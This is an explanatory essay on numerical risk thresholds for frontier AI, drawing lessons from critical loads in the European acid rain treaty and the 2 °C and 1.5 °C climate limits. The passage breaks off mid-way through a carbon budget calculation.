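# Numerical thresholds for AI risk: who can set them and how they change what counts as a problem

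## What a risk threshold is and how it can change the problem

A risk threshold is a value, fixed in advance, beyond which people treat a case differently. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Governments and companies now set thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how older industries set thresholds and noted that AI companies had so far set limits on model capabilities. None seemed to have a clear limit on how much harm it would accept,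 and at what likelihood.

Climate policy has a much better-known threshold, the 2 °C of warming that governments wrote into the Paris Agreement of 2015. An assessment body for AI could publish a number like that too. (An assessment body is an institution that gathers and judges evidence about a risk, whether or not it has the authority to decide what to do about it. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC.) To take an invented example, a scientific panel could declare that the chance of AI causing more than 1,000 deaths in a single event must stay below one in 100,000 a year. The panel could not derive that threshold from measurement alone, and once it existed, people would start watching some things and stop watching others.

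### Four kinds of threshold

The invented limit is a risk threshold, which is the highest estimated likelihood and severity of harm that somebody accepts. Most existing AI thresholds instead rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.

The crudest proxy is computing power. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, and the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. Training compute is attractive to regulators because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. But it tracks risk only indirectly. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but neither relationship is close. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds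 for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes the two resulting errors. Better algorithms can give dangerous abilities to a model below the threshold, and evaluators may have to spend their time on large models that turn out to be harmless.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers added safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied safety measures to levels of ability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies of the same type. Testers can examine a model's abilities directly, so capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute. But it leaves out everything outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society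 has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and rarely asked how likely that was, and they warned that thresholds set this way may be too strict. Such thresholds could presumably also be too lax if a modest ability reaches a very large number of users.

A risk threshold limits risk directly, so it needs no proxy. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. But somebody then has to estimate that chance. Aviation regulators have accident records and understand well how aircraft fail, whereas frontier AI has a short record and may fail in ways that nobody has seen. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute and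 the OECD held at the AI Action Summit, where some participants objected that nuclear power was also a young industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that the attempt is premature, but it does not make today's estimates any better, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to estimate low.

Finally, a harm threshold is the amount of damage above which the law counts an event as catastrophic. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, uses more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. Courts and companies can work with these figures because they know how to count casualties and dollars. The figures cover severity but not likelihood, so the law has to address likelihood in separate wording. They also leave out harm spread across many smaller events. A thousand separate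 frauds of a million dollars each add up to a billion dollars, but none of them comes near the threshold. Some developers use a related kind of threshold that the Frontier Model Forum calls outcome-based. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one.

All of these differ from a red line, which prohibits some use or behaviour of AI outright and is usually stated in words, without a probability.

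### Measuring a risk and deciding how much to accept

The usual way to put likelihood and severity together is expected harm. If harm can occur in several ways, and way $i$ has probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, then

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i .$$

A one-in-100 chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but that calculation doesn't settle whether they are equally acceptable. Regulators who limit fatalities therefore tend to use several pairs of frequency and number of deaths instead of a single expected total. They plot the number of deaths on one axis and the frequency of accidents at least that deadly on the other, and draw a line to mark the limit. The worse they consider one large disaster compared with many small accidents, the more steeply the line falls.

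A panel that published only the invented limit would leave a great deal undecided, because "more than 1,000 deaths" has no upper end. At a probability of one in 100,000 a year, an event that kills barely more than 1,000 people amounts to about 0.01 expected deaths a year, which is far stricter than what most societies require of road traffic. If the event would kill all eight billion people alive, the same limit allows 80,000 expected deaths a year.

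People can agree on every fact about a risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with its help. More testing could make that figure more precise, but it could not establish whether 0.01% is too much. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the harm against the model's benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when all of these quantities are uncertain.

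Choosing to use a numerical limit is itself partly an ethical decision. Numerical limits tend to favour utility because they are based on outcomes and general welfare, whereas other criteria depend on whether the people exposed have consented, or whether the operator uses the best available technology. A regulator can build some fairness into the numbers. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States have to meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are at risk. But according to Koessler and colleagues, the people who choose a criterion rarely make the ethical view behind it explicit. Participants at the OECD workshop made a similar complaint. Setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and expressing it as a probability can hide how much of that decision is a value judgement.

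In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter concluded that numerical rules appeal most to officials whose authority is weak, because a calculation lets them decide without seeming to. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted stricter rules for its cost-benefit analysis of dams and waterways while rival agencies and hostile interests were attacking its decisions. Nineteenth-century British actuaries, whose standing was more secure, insisted that their work required judgement. If Porter is right, assessment bodies with weak mandates will be the most tempted to present a limit as a finding, even though they have the least authority to choose one.

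Such a body can still estimate the risk at each level of capability, or work out what limit follows from a government's stated values. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate source of those values.

### How a limit reframes a problem

To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, diagnosis of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. This standard definition comes from *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Entman. His example is American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

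Framing also affects how people respond to numbers. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same two programmes by deaths (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do), only 22% chose the certain option. This was a survey question, however, and a ministry with analysts and months to think may be harder to sway. Entman also notes that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence its readers.

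Whoever writes a limit has to pick a unit, and the invented limit uses deaths in a single event, per year. Sociologists use the word "commensuration" for comparing different things by a single metric. A common unit for cyberattacks and pathogens lets a company see where a given effort on safety would do the most good. But choosing the unit also settles matters that look like details. If the limit of one in 100,000 applies to each AI system separately, then 100 systems that only just comply, and that fail independently, produce a combined chance of about one in 1,000. If it applies to all AI together, somebody has to divide the allowance among developers.

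After that, people tend to argue about the threshold's value rather than its unit. Entman describes something similar in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when politicians and newspapers argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first and probably go to war later. They hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Compute thresholds may be a milder example. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. Their values differed tenfold, but both governments chose to measure training compute.

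A threshold also makes cases below it unremarkable. Nobody has to explain a model that falls just short, even if it can do almost everything that a model just above the threshold can. Regulators sometimes design against this effect. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those two values, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A single AI threshold would have no such middle band.

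People then monitor distance from the threshold, and those being monitored adjust their behavior. Espeland and Stevens (2008), in *A Sociology of Quantification*, list this "reactivity" as one of five dimensions of producing and communicating numbers. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of it in monetary policy in 1975, warning that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in the 1990s, gave Goodhart's point its popular wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The severity of the problem should depend on the kind of threshold. Under a compute threshold, a developer can cut training compute and recover the lost ability by other means, which improves the proxy without reducing the risk. A risk threshold has no proxy to exploit,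 but the risk estimate is open to pressure, and an outsider will find a biased estimate harder to catch than a false count of FLOP.

A limit also creates a duty for someone. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model above the line must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. Creating such duties is much of the reason for having thresholds. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that has fixed its limit beforehand will find it harder to argue, once the estimate is in, that the risk was acceptable all along. The duty usually falls on whoever controls the quantity being measured, and that allocation implies a theory of what causes the harm. A rule about training compute makes the developer responsible, but it places no duty on the customer who connects the model to a power grid or on the health ministry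 that has no plan for an epidemic.

Last, a threshold leaves out harms that nobody can state in its unit. A limit on deaths in a single event does not cover a slow loss of privacy, discrimination in hiring, or a concentration of political power that kills no one. Entman's remark that "most frames are defined by what they omit as well as include" applies here, since the monitoring data do not record the missing harms. Participants at the OECD workshop saw a hint of this in AI companies' own policies, which mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. They warned of groupthink and asked for regular reviews against a broader range of harms. It is hard to know how far the thresholds caused that agreement, because the companies may have picked those dangers as the worst ones and set thresholds for them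 afterwards.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A limit can only have these effects if people take it up, and many expert pronouncements are ignored. The best evidence on why comes from research on environmental assessments, which uses three tests. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces them through a series of imaginary situations. In the first, one scientist advises one official, and the advice needs salience, meaning that it bears on a choice the official actually faces. (Entman uses the same word for prominence in a text.) When a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official also has to judge credibility, or whose claims are scientifically sound. When a second official with other interests is involved, legitimacy matters too, because both officials will want to know whether the process was fair and took account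 of their concerns.

Assessments have failed each of the less obvious tests. Governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it pursued questions that were of little interest to them. The IPCC's founders gave priority to credibility through peer review and careful vetting, but in its early years participants from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

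Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe how their research programme arrived at these tests. The team first expected an assessment's influence to depend mainly on what its report contained and how close its authors were to policymakers. Midway through, they stopped treating reports as the right thing to study and decided that influence depended on the whole process by which scientists, officials and others argued and learned from one another, before and after publication. They also concluded that an assessment has to reach some minimum on all three tests, though doing so does not guarantee influence. The cases in their book range from a 1985 climate assessment at Villach in Austria, which transformed the debate where earlier ones had failed, to farmers in Zimbabwe deciding whether to plant by seasonal rainfall forecasts.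 Another chapter covers why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in rich countries. The team found that each audience judges salience, credibility and legitimacy for itself, so the same assessment can pass with one audience and fail with another.

A related article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), also found that efforts to bring science into policy work better when they strengthen all three qualities at once. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on warning the public about eruptions, the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. This evidence is broad but weak. Clark and colleagues say that their book explores propositions and does not test hypotheses, and they chose cases for variety. Some of their cases also suggest that the political context explains much of the outcome. The three qualities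 are probably more useful for explaining why an assessment failed than for predicting which one will succeed.

For a panel that wants to announce a number, passing one test can make another harder to pass. Cash and colleagues found that involving officials in an assessment makes it more relevant to them but can also make the science look political. Keeping officials out protects credibility but produces answers to questions that nobody in government asked. A numerical limit makes this conflict sharper. It is about as relevant as advice can be, because it tells a minister when to act, but it also contains a value judgement, which critics who dislike it can use to attack the science. Governments that had no part in choosing the number can also object on grounds of fairness. However, Cash and colleagues note that people trust information more readily when others already trust it, so a limit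 that wins a few important backers early might spread faster than its evidence alone would warrant.

Five questions bring all this to bear on a particular limit, in AI or in an older field:

1. Who chose the number, and did they have the authority to decide how much harm other people should accept?
2. On what evidence did they choose it, and at which point did the evidence run out and judgement take over?
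3. What decision hung on it? A number that triggers a duty is a different thing from one that decorates a declaration.
4. What did it bring into view that people had not measured, or had not treated as anyone's responsibility?
5. What did it leave out, and did anybody come back for those harms later?

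## Critical loads in the European acid rain treaty

Under the European treaty on acid rain, scientists working for governments calculated a limit, which the governments then used to decide how much each country had to cut its sulphur emissions. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in cloud droplets and fall to earth. By the 1980s fish had disappeared from thousands of lakes, many of them far from any industry. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) explains that countries found this hard to settle because Europe's prevailing wind carries pollution towards the north-east, and northern Europe is more sensitive to acid than the south. The countries that suffered most therefore depended on cuts by their neighbours, some of them across the iron curtain.

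Governments from both sides of the Cold War joined the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. In 1985, twenty-one of them signed the Helsinki Protocol, which required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that the negotiators had no integrated computer model. The 30% target was easy to understand and most parties met it, but it did not account for ecological effects, so cutting a tonne of sulphur that would have landed harmlessly on limestone counted as much as cutting a tonne that would have acidified a lake.

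### What a critical load is

Nordic scientists promoted an alternative called the critical load. Seven of them wrote a discussion paper on it in 1986, and delegations from UNECE countries settled the definition at a workshop in Skokloster, Sweden, in 1988. A critical load is an estimate of the exposure to pollutants below which, according to present knowledge, specified sensitive parts of the environment suffer no significant harm. For acid rain, this means the most acid an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. Soil derived from limestone neutralises acid readily, so it has a high critical load, while soil on granite has a low one.

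To calculate the load, scientists choose what they want to protect, decide what chemical conditions would harm it, and work back to the amount of acid that would produce those conditions. Hornung and Skeffington (1993), in *Critical loads*, the proceedings of a British conference, give one of the standard equations:

$$\text{critical load} = W - U - L - N$$

Here $W$ is the supply of acid-neutralising minerals from weathering rock, and $U$ is the amount of these minerals that plants take up. $L$ is the alkalinity that must remain in the drainage water to keep the chosen organism safe, and $N$ is the acidity that nitrogen reactions in the soil generate.

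Skeffington, who worked for the electricity company National Power, applied this to a hypothetical valley with slowly weathering rock, where $W$ is 11.3, $U$ is zero and $N$ is −4.5. All figures are in milliequivalents (a measure of the amount of acid) per square metre per year. The UNECE's criterion for forest soils sets $L$ at −408, because trees tolerate quite acidic water, and this gives a critical load of 424. Its criterion for freshwater life sets $L$ at 27.2, which gives a critical load of −11.4, meaning that the water would miss the standard even if no acid fell. The critical load for keeping the soil as it is now is about 20.

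The rock and rainfall are the same in all of these calculations, so chemistry alone cannot account for the difference between 424 and −11.4. The result also depends on whether someone chooses to protect the valley's trees, soil or fish. Skeffington also found that the UNECE's forest criterion no longer matched what the Skokloster workshop had agreed, and he wondered whether anyone had noticed. The workshop wanted soils to keep their reserves of neutralising minerals, whereas the later criterion allowed acid to deplete them as long as the trees survived.

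Scientists tried to keep the political decision separate by using another term, "target load", for a level of pollution that governments agree to aim for after considering costs. A target load can be above the critical load, which accepts some damage, or below it, which adds a margin of safety.

### National maps and the RAINS model

Each government was responsible for mapping critical loads on its own territory, using recommended methods. A coordination centre in the Netherlands combined the national maps and filled in the countries that had sent nothing. Officials could then lay a map of acid deposition over the combined map to see where deposition exceeded the critical load. A Norwegian centre used weather patterns to estimate how much of the acid in each place came from each country.

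All this went into RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a computer model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had been developing since 1983. RAINS linked emissions and the cost of controlling them to the movement of pollution through the air and its effects on ecosystems. At first, users could only propose a set of national cuts and see what would happen. Amann, Cofala and colleagues (2004), in *The RAINS model*, recall that negotiators became interested once users could also specify an environmental target and get the cheapest combination of cuts that would meet it.

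### The gap-closure rule

Before the model changed their minds, according to Hordijk and Amann, negotiators planned to follow the 30% agreement with a uniform 60% cut in every country's emissions. What they adopted was a 60% cut in the gap between deposition and critical loads. For a place where deposition in 1990 was above the critical load, the rule is

$$D_{\text{target}} = D_{1990} - 0.6\,(D_{1990} - CL),$$

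where $D$ is deposition and $CL$ is the critical load. In outline, RAINS then solved the following problem:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i C_i(r_i) \quad \text{so that} \quad \sum_i t_{ij}(E_i - r_i) \le D_{\text{target},j} \ \text{ for each place } j.$$

Country $i$ emits $E_i$ and cuts its emissions by $r_i$ at a cost of $C_i(r_i)$. A share $t_{ij}$ of its emissions lands in place $j$.

In an invented example with two countries, Southland emits 100 units of sulphur a year, and 40 of them land in Northland. Northland emits 40 units, and 20 of them land on its own territory. Northland therefore receives 60 units, but its granite soils have a critical load of only 10, leaving a gap of 50. Closing 60% of the gap means removing 30 units of deposition. Southland sits on limestone and has no gap. It has done little about sulphur so far, so it can cut a unit of emissions for 1 million euros, while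 Northland has used up its cheap options and pays 3 million.

Lowering deposition in Northland by one unit requires cutting emissions by 2.5 units in Southland, at a cost of 2.5 million, or by 2 units in Northland, at a cost of 6 million. Under the cheapest plan, Southland makes all the cuts.

| Plan | Southland cuts | Northland cuts | Deposition in Northland | Total cost (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
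| Equal 30% cuts | 30 | 12 | 42 | 66 |
| Equal 50% cuts | 50 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| 60% gap closure at least cost | 75 | 0 | 30 | 75 |

Gap closure protects Northland just as well as equal 50% cuts do, and it saves 35 million euros. But Southland's bill rises from 50 to 75 million, and none of the benefit in the example is within its borders. In practice, each further cut costs a country more, so a real solution would spread the cuts more widely. Still, the unequal burden is why negotiators took so long to accept gap closure. Equal cuts look fair, and unequal ones can distort competition between industries.

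In 1992 negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one of them, the share of ecosystems receiving sulphur above their critical loads fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With only minor alterations, this scenario became the basis of the 1994 Oslo Protocol on further reduction of sulphur emissions. Hordijk and Amann estimate that it saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts.

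The treaty bound parties to national emission ceilings and to technical standards for large new combustion plants. Staying below critical loads was a long-term aim, which parties had to pursue "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs". Some governments also accepted smaller emission cuts than the model had assigned them. Under the Oslo Protocol, any party whose ceiling fell short of its share of the 60% closure was to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations".

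### Why governments accepted it

Hordijk and Amann each led the work on RAINS at IIASA, so their account of its success is not neutral, but much of it is plausible. IIASA was funded by scientific organisations in both East and West, and its researchers came from many countries, so delegates had little reason to suspect that the model favoured one nation. Governments had also supplied the maps, so a minister could hardly dismiss a critical load as foreign propaganda when the ministry's own scientists had calculated it. Tuinstra later argued in *European air pollution assessments* that countries need their own scientific base even to follow such analyses.

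Negotiators could also request simulations from the model. Amann and colleagues describe a working group that would study one set of results and then ask for different or more refined simulations. (For the next treaty, signed in Gothenburg in 1999, IIASA put a version of the model online, and users ran more than 8,000 scenarios.) At first delegates worried a good deal about uncertainty in the simulations. Later they turned to the political assumptions, perhaps because they realised that these were less reliable than the model. Or some delegates may have raised uncertainty only to delay a vote until they had more support at home.

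The definition made agreement easier because it relied on "present knowledge", which changes, so a government could accept a critical load without accepting it permanently. The treaty scheduled a first review for 1997. A UNECE (2000) paper later recommended changing the definition to take account of the sustainability of ecosystems. In 2017 the coordination centre compiled new critical loads from national submissions, and according to IIASA's *CIAM reports*, these went into the successor to RAINS.

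Patt's *Analytic Frameworks and Politics* gives a less flattering explanation. European policymakers had tried cost-benefit analysis of acid rain and found the results of little use. Critical loads involved many of the same uncertainties and political decisions, but for a while people saw them as more reliable and less value-laden. Patt thinks policymakers overlooked these problems because they wanted to act quickly. This fits Porter's account of officials who prefer a calculation to an open choice. The valley whose critical load could be 424 or −11.4 also suggests Patt is right about the hidden decisions. Both explanations could be true, since governments may have trusted the process for good reasons and also believed it was more objective than it was.

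### Objections

Skeffington complained in 1992 that critical loads had been developed in private. Scientists without a government nomination could not attend the Skokloster workshop, however expert they were, and outsiders could not reproduce the British maps from the published reports. Two of those reports mistakenly showed map squares where sulphur exceeded its limit but total acidity did not, which was impossible under the method used. Skeffington's employer burned coal and stood to lose from strict limits, but anyone could check the error. The process was much more open to negotiators than to other scientists, so it gained relevance and legitimacy but lost some credibility.

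His preferred model was the American acid rain programme, which put its reports through several rounds of independent review and marked how certain each statement was. He admitted that politicians decided on emission cuts before the assessment was ready.

He also doubted that a critical load is really a threshold, since Loch Enoch in south-west Scotland was becoming less acidic even though deposition was far above its critical load. His own simulations provide the best reply. With deposition somewhat above the critical load, the water improved but did not reach the chosen standard within 500 years, whereas with deposition below it, the water reached the standard after 190 years. The critical load therefore predicted whether the water would eventually reach the standard, but it was a poor guide to whether conditions were improving now or how long recovery would take.

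Errors in the chemistry also change how much pollution countries have to pay to cut. If Northland's critical load were 20 instead of 10, Southland would have to cut 60 units instead of 75. Amann and colleagues reply that relative targets reduce this problem, since some of a model's biases cancel out when users compare two of its results. That helps with errors in the modelled deposition, but an error in the critical load still makes the gap wrong. A later IIASA report on a plan to close half the gap provides better evidence. It found that some of the most important uncertainties in critical loads made no significant difference to the results. Later versions of the model also let a country miss the target in one place if it did better elsewhere, so that a single doubtful estimate could not impose huge costs on half of Europe.

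Soil chemistry doesn't determine the 60% figure, either. If negotiators had chosen 80%, Southland acting alone would have had to stop emitting sulphur. The modellers accept that the chemistry doesn't settle the percentage, and say they deliberately left such choices to the negotiators. That division of labour seems right, and delegates at least knew they were choosing the percentage, whereas the choice between trees and fish was much harder for them to see.

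It is harder to say whether the limit caused the fall in pollution. European sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60% in the two decades before 2007, and Hordijk and Amann say that the Oslo Protocol contributed. But in their chart, part of the reduction comes from changes in the energy supply and better energy technology, and only the rest from equipment that removes sulphur. Other laws may have done more than the protocol to get that equipment installed, such as the European directive that already required large cuts from existing power stations. The protocol came into force only in August 1998, near the end of a decade in which emissions had fallen sharply. Governments can act on a treaty before it binds them, though, and Britain had built critical loads into its pollution strategy by 1990. There is much stronger evidence that critical loads changed how governments divided up the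 cuts than that they made the total larger.

### What the limit left out

Critical loads reflect the British side of an older disagreement about what pollution is. Skeffington, drawing on a book about British and German acid rain policy, writes that in the British view a substance pollutes if it does damage, while in a German view its presence is enough. Under the German view, the remedy is to use the best available control technology everywhere, without having to study lakes first. The Oslo Protocol kept some of the German approach in its technical standards, but its country targets followed the British view.

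Those targets left out damage that nobody could map. The treaty's preamble mentions historic monuments and human health, but the critical loads for sulphur covered only ecosystems. British officials conceded in 1992 that they could not yet calculate critical loads for buildings and did not properly understand the role of nitrogen and ammonia. The Gothenburg Protocol later covered both pollutants, along with ozone. Hordijk and Amann say that both treaties overlooked fine airborne particles, which by their estimate shortened the average European life by more than nine months. A European Union strategy addressed this health risk in 2005, again with the help of RAINS.

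The model also excluded burning less coal as a remedy, because it took each country's future energy use as given and calculated the cheapest way to control the resulting emissions. Researchers later linked RAINS to an energy model to see how much this mattered. Amann and colleagues report that if European countries changed their energy supply to comply with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the cost of meeting the European Union's air pollution ceilings would fall by up to 40%.

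## The 2 °C and 1.5 °C climate limits

In climate policy, governments chose the limit and scientists then worked out what it would require, the reverse of the order in the acid rain treaty. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. The IPCC set neither figure, though people often credit it with both.

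### Where 2 °C came from

The 2 °C figure goes back to the Yale economist William Nordhaus, according to climatechange.ie's *How did we end up with a 2C climate limit?* In 1975 he wrote a working paper, *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, for IIASA, which later built the acid rain model. He suggested keeping the climate within its normal range of long-term variation, and wrote that warming of 2 or 3 °C above the temperature at the time would take it outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. He had no estimate of the damage at 2 °C, and he called this way of setting a standard deeply unsatisfactory. His later models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, produced a much higher figure. In the version he was using when he won the Nobel prize in 2018, the best outcome was warming of about 3.5 °C in 2100.

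In 1990 a report for the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a small panel set up by two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions after the 1985 Villach assessment, proposed limiting warming to 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, on the grounds that the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise quickly beyond that point. The report also warned that warming of more than 1 °C might bring rapid and unpredictable changes. It treated 1 °C as the safer limit but probably an unrealistic one, so the 2 °C figure partly reflected a judgement about feasibility from early on.

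In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the political scientist Roger Pielke traces the Paris figure to a 1995 statement by the WBGU, a council of experts that advises the German government on global change. The WBGU took the range of global temperatures in which today's ecosystems had developed, from 10.4 °C in the last ice age to 16.1 °C in the last warm period, and widened it by half a degree at each end. This put the maximum at 16.6 °C, about 2 °C above the pre-industrial average of roughly 14.6 °C. The half-degree margin was a judgement. The same method gives 1.5 °C with no margin and 2.5 °C with a margin of a full degree.

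In June 1996, the European Union's environment ministers became the first political body to support the limit, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*. Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* says the ministers relied on studies of climate impacts in the IPCC's second assessment, which had not recommended a limit. The climate scientist Bill Hare quotes the ministers' conclusion that temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level" and that carbon dioxide should therefore stay below 550 parts per million.

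Those two numbers did not fit together well. The eventual warming from a concentration $C$ of carbon dioxide is roughly

$$\Delta T = S \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{280}\right),$$

where 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial concentration and $S$ is the warming that a doubling would cause. The IPCC's best estimate of $S$ at the time was 2.5 °C, which gives 2.4 °C of warming at 550 parts per million. Its current best estimate of 3 °C gives 2.9 °C. The ministers' figures agree only if $S$ is close to 2 °C. In the years that followed, governments kept the temperature and let the concentration go.

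The limit became global at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. A small group of leaders wrote the Copenhagen Accord, which recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, but the full conference only took note of it. A year later in Cancún, the parties formally adopted the limit over Bolivia's objection. Their decision described deep emission cuts as required "according to science" and cited the IPCC's fourth assessment. Both texts attributed to science a limit that politicians had chosen.

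### Why the IPCC did not choose

The climate treaty of 1992, under which all these conferences meet, aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but does not define "dangerous". The IPCC, which two UN agencies had founded in 1988, was a natural body to ask for a definition, but its governing principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". In its 2001 synthesis report, the IPCC applied this principle to the treaty's wording. It wrote that science can supply evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes".

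This restraint also has a political history. Members of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases did not represent governments, and they were willing to discuss limits. Several governments, above all the United States, wanted a body they could supervise, and after 1990 the advisory group faded away while the IPCC took over. Governments nominate the IPCC's authors and approve the summaries of its reports line by line. Even if the IPCC's principles allowed it to announce a limit, it could hardly do so against the wishes of a major oil exporter. An "IPCC for AI", which some people have called for, could face the same constraint.

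Knutti and three colleagues pointed out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016) that no scientific assessment had ever justified 2 °C as a safe level of warming, although much of the public believed one had. They did not blame scientists for this, since science alone cannot determine how much warming is safe.

### How 1.5 °C entered

Countries that expected serious harm below 2 °C never accepted that limit as safe. From 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States called for a limit of 1.5 °C, and at Copenhagen its delegates campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". More than 100 countries, including most of the poorest, supported them. The Copenhagen Accord did not adopt the 1.5 °C limit, but it provided for a review by 2015 that would consider it, and the Cancún decision made that review official.

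The review included a "structured expert dialogue", a series of meetings from 2013 to 2015 in which more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, answered governments' questions face to face. The final report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C is safe. It described 2 °C as a "defence line" that governments should hold and, if possible, push lower. It also noted that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust.

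In Paris, a coalition of rich and poor countries led by the Marshall Islands got 1.5 °C into the agreement as a limit to pursue. The accompanying decision invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it. Governments therefore wrote the number into a treaty before they asked for a full assessment of it. Of the three tests that Cash and colleagues proposed, legitimacy mattered most here. The countries most exposed to harm had said what they could not accept, and the 2 °C limit, negotiated largely among big emitters, had not taken account of them.

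The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018) then supplied much of the missing evidence. It estimated that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C, and that sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C. The parties had requested the report, but at a conference in Poland two months after its release, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let them "welcome" it.

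### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Governments and companies can't directly control the global temperature, so a temperature limit has to be translated into something they can control, such as emissions. The 2018 report did this with model pathways. In the pathways that kept warming to 1.5 °C, or exceeded it only slightly and briefly, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050, meaning that people removed as much carbon dioxide from the air as they added. In the 2 °C pathways, emissions fell by about 25% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070.

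The report also gave carbon budgets. A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming within a given limit. Budgets are possible because the warming from carbon dioxide depends on the total emitted over time, and the relationship is close to a straight line. The remaining budget is roughly

$$B = \frac{T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{other}}}{k},$$

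where $k$ is the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. $T_{\text{other}}$ is the net further warming expected from everything else, such as methane. It includes an awkward result of cleaning up acid rain: sulphur particles reflect sunlight, so removing them from the air also removes some cooling.

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a convenient value for $k$ from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which is that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1 °C. Human activity had warmed the world by 1.37 °C in 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *全球增溫控在1.5度內 碳預算估不到4年耗盡* (2026). That leaves 0.13 °C, and ignoring $T_{\text{other}}$ for the moment,

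$$B = \frac{1.5 - 1.37}{0.1} \times 200 = 260 \text{ billion tonnes}.$$

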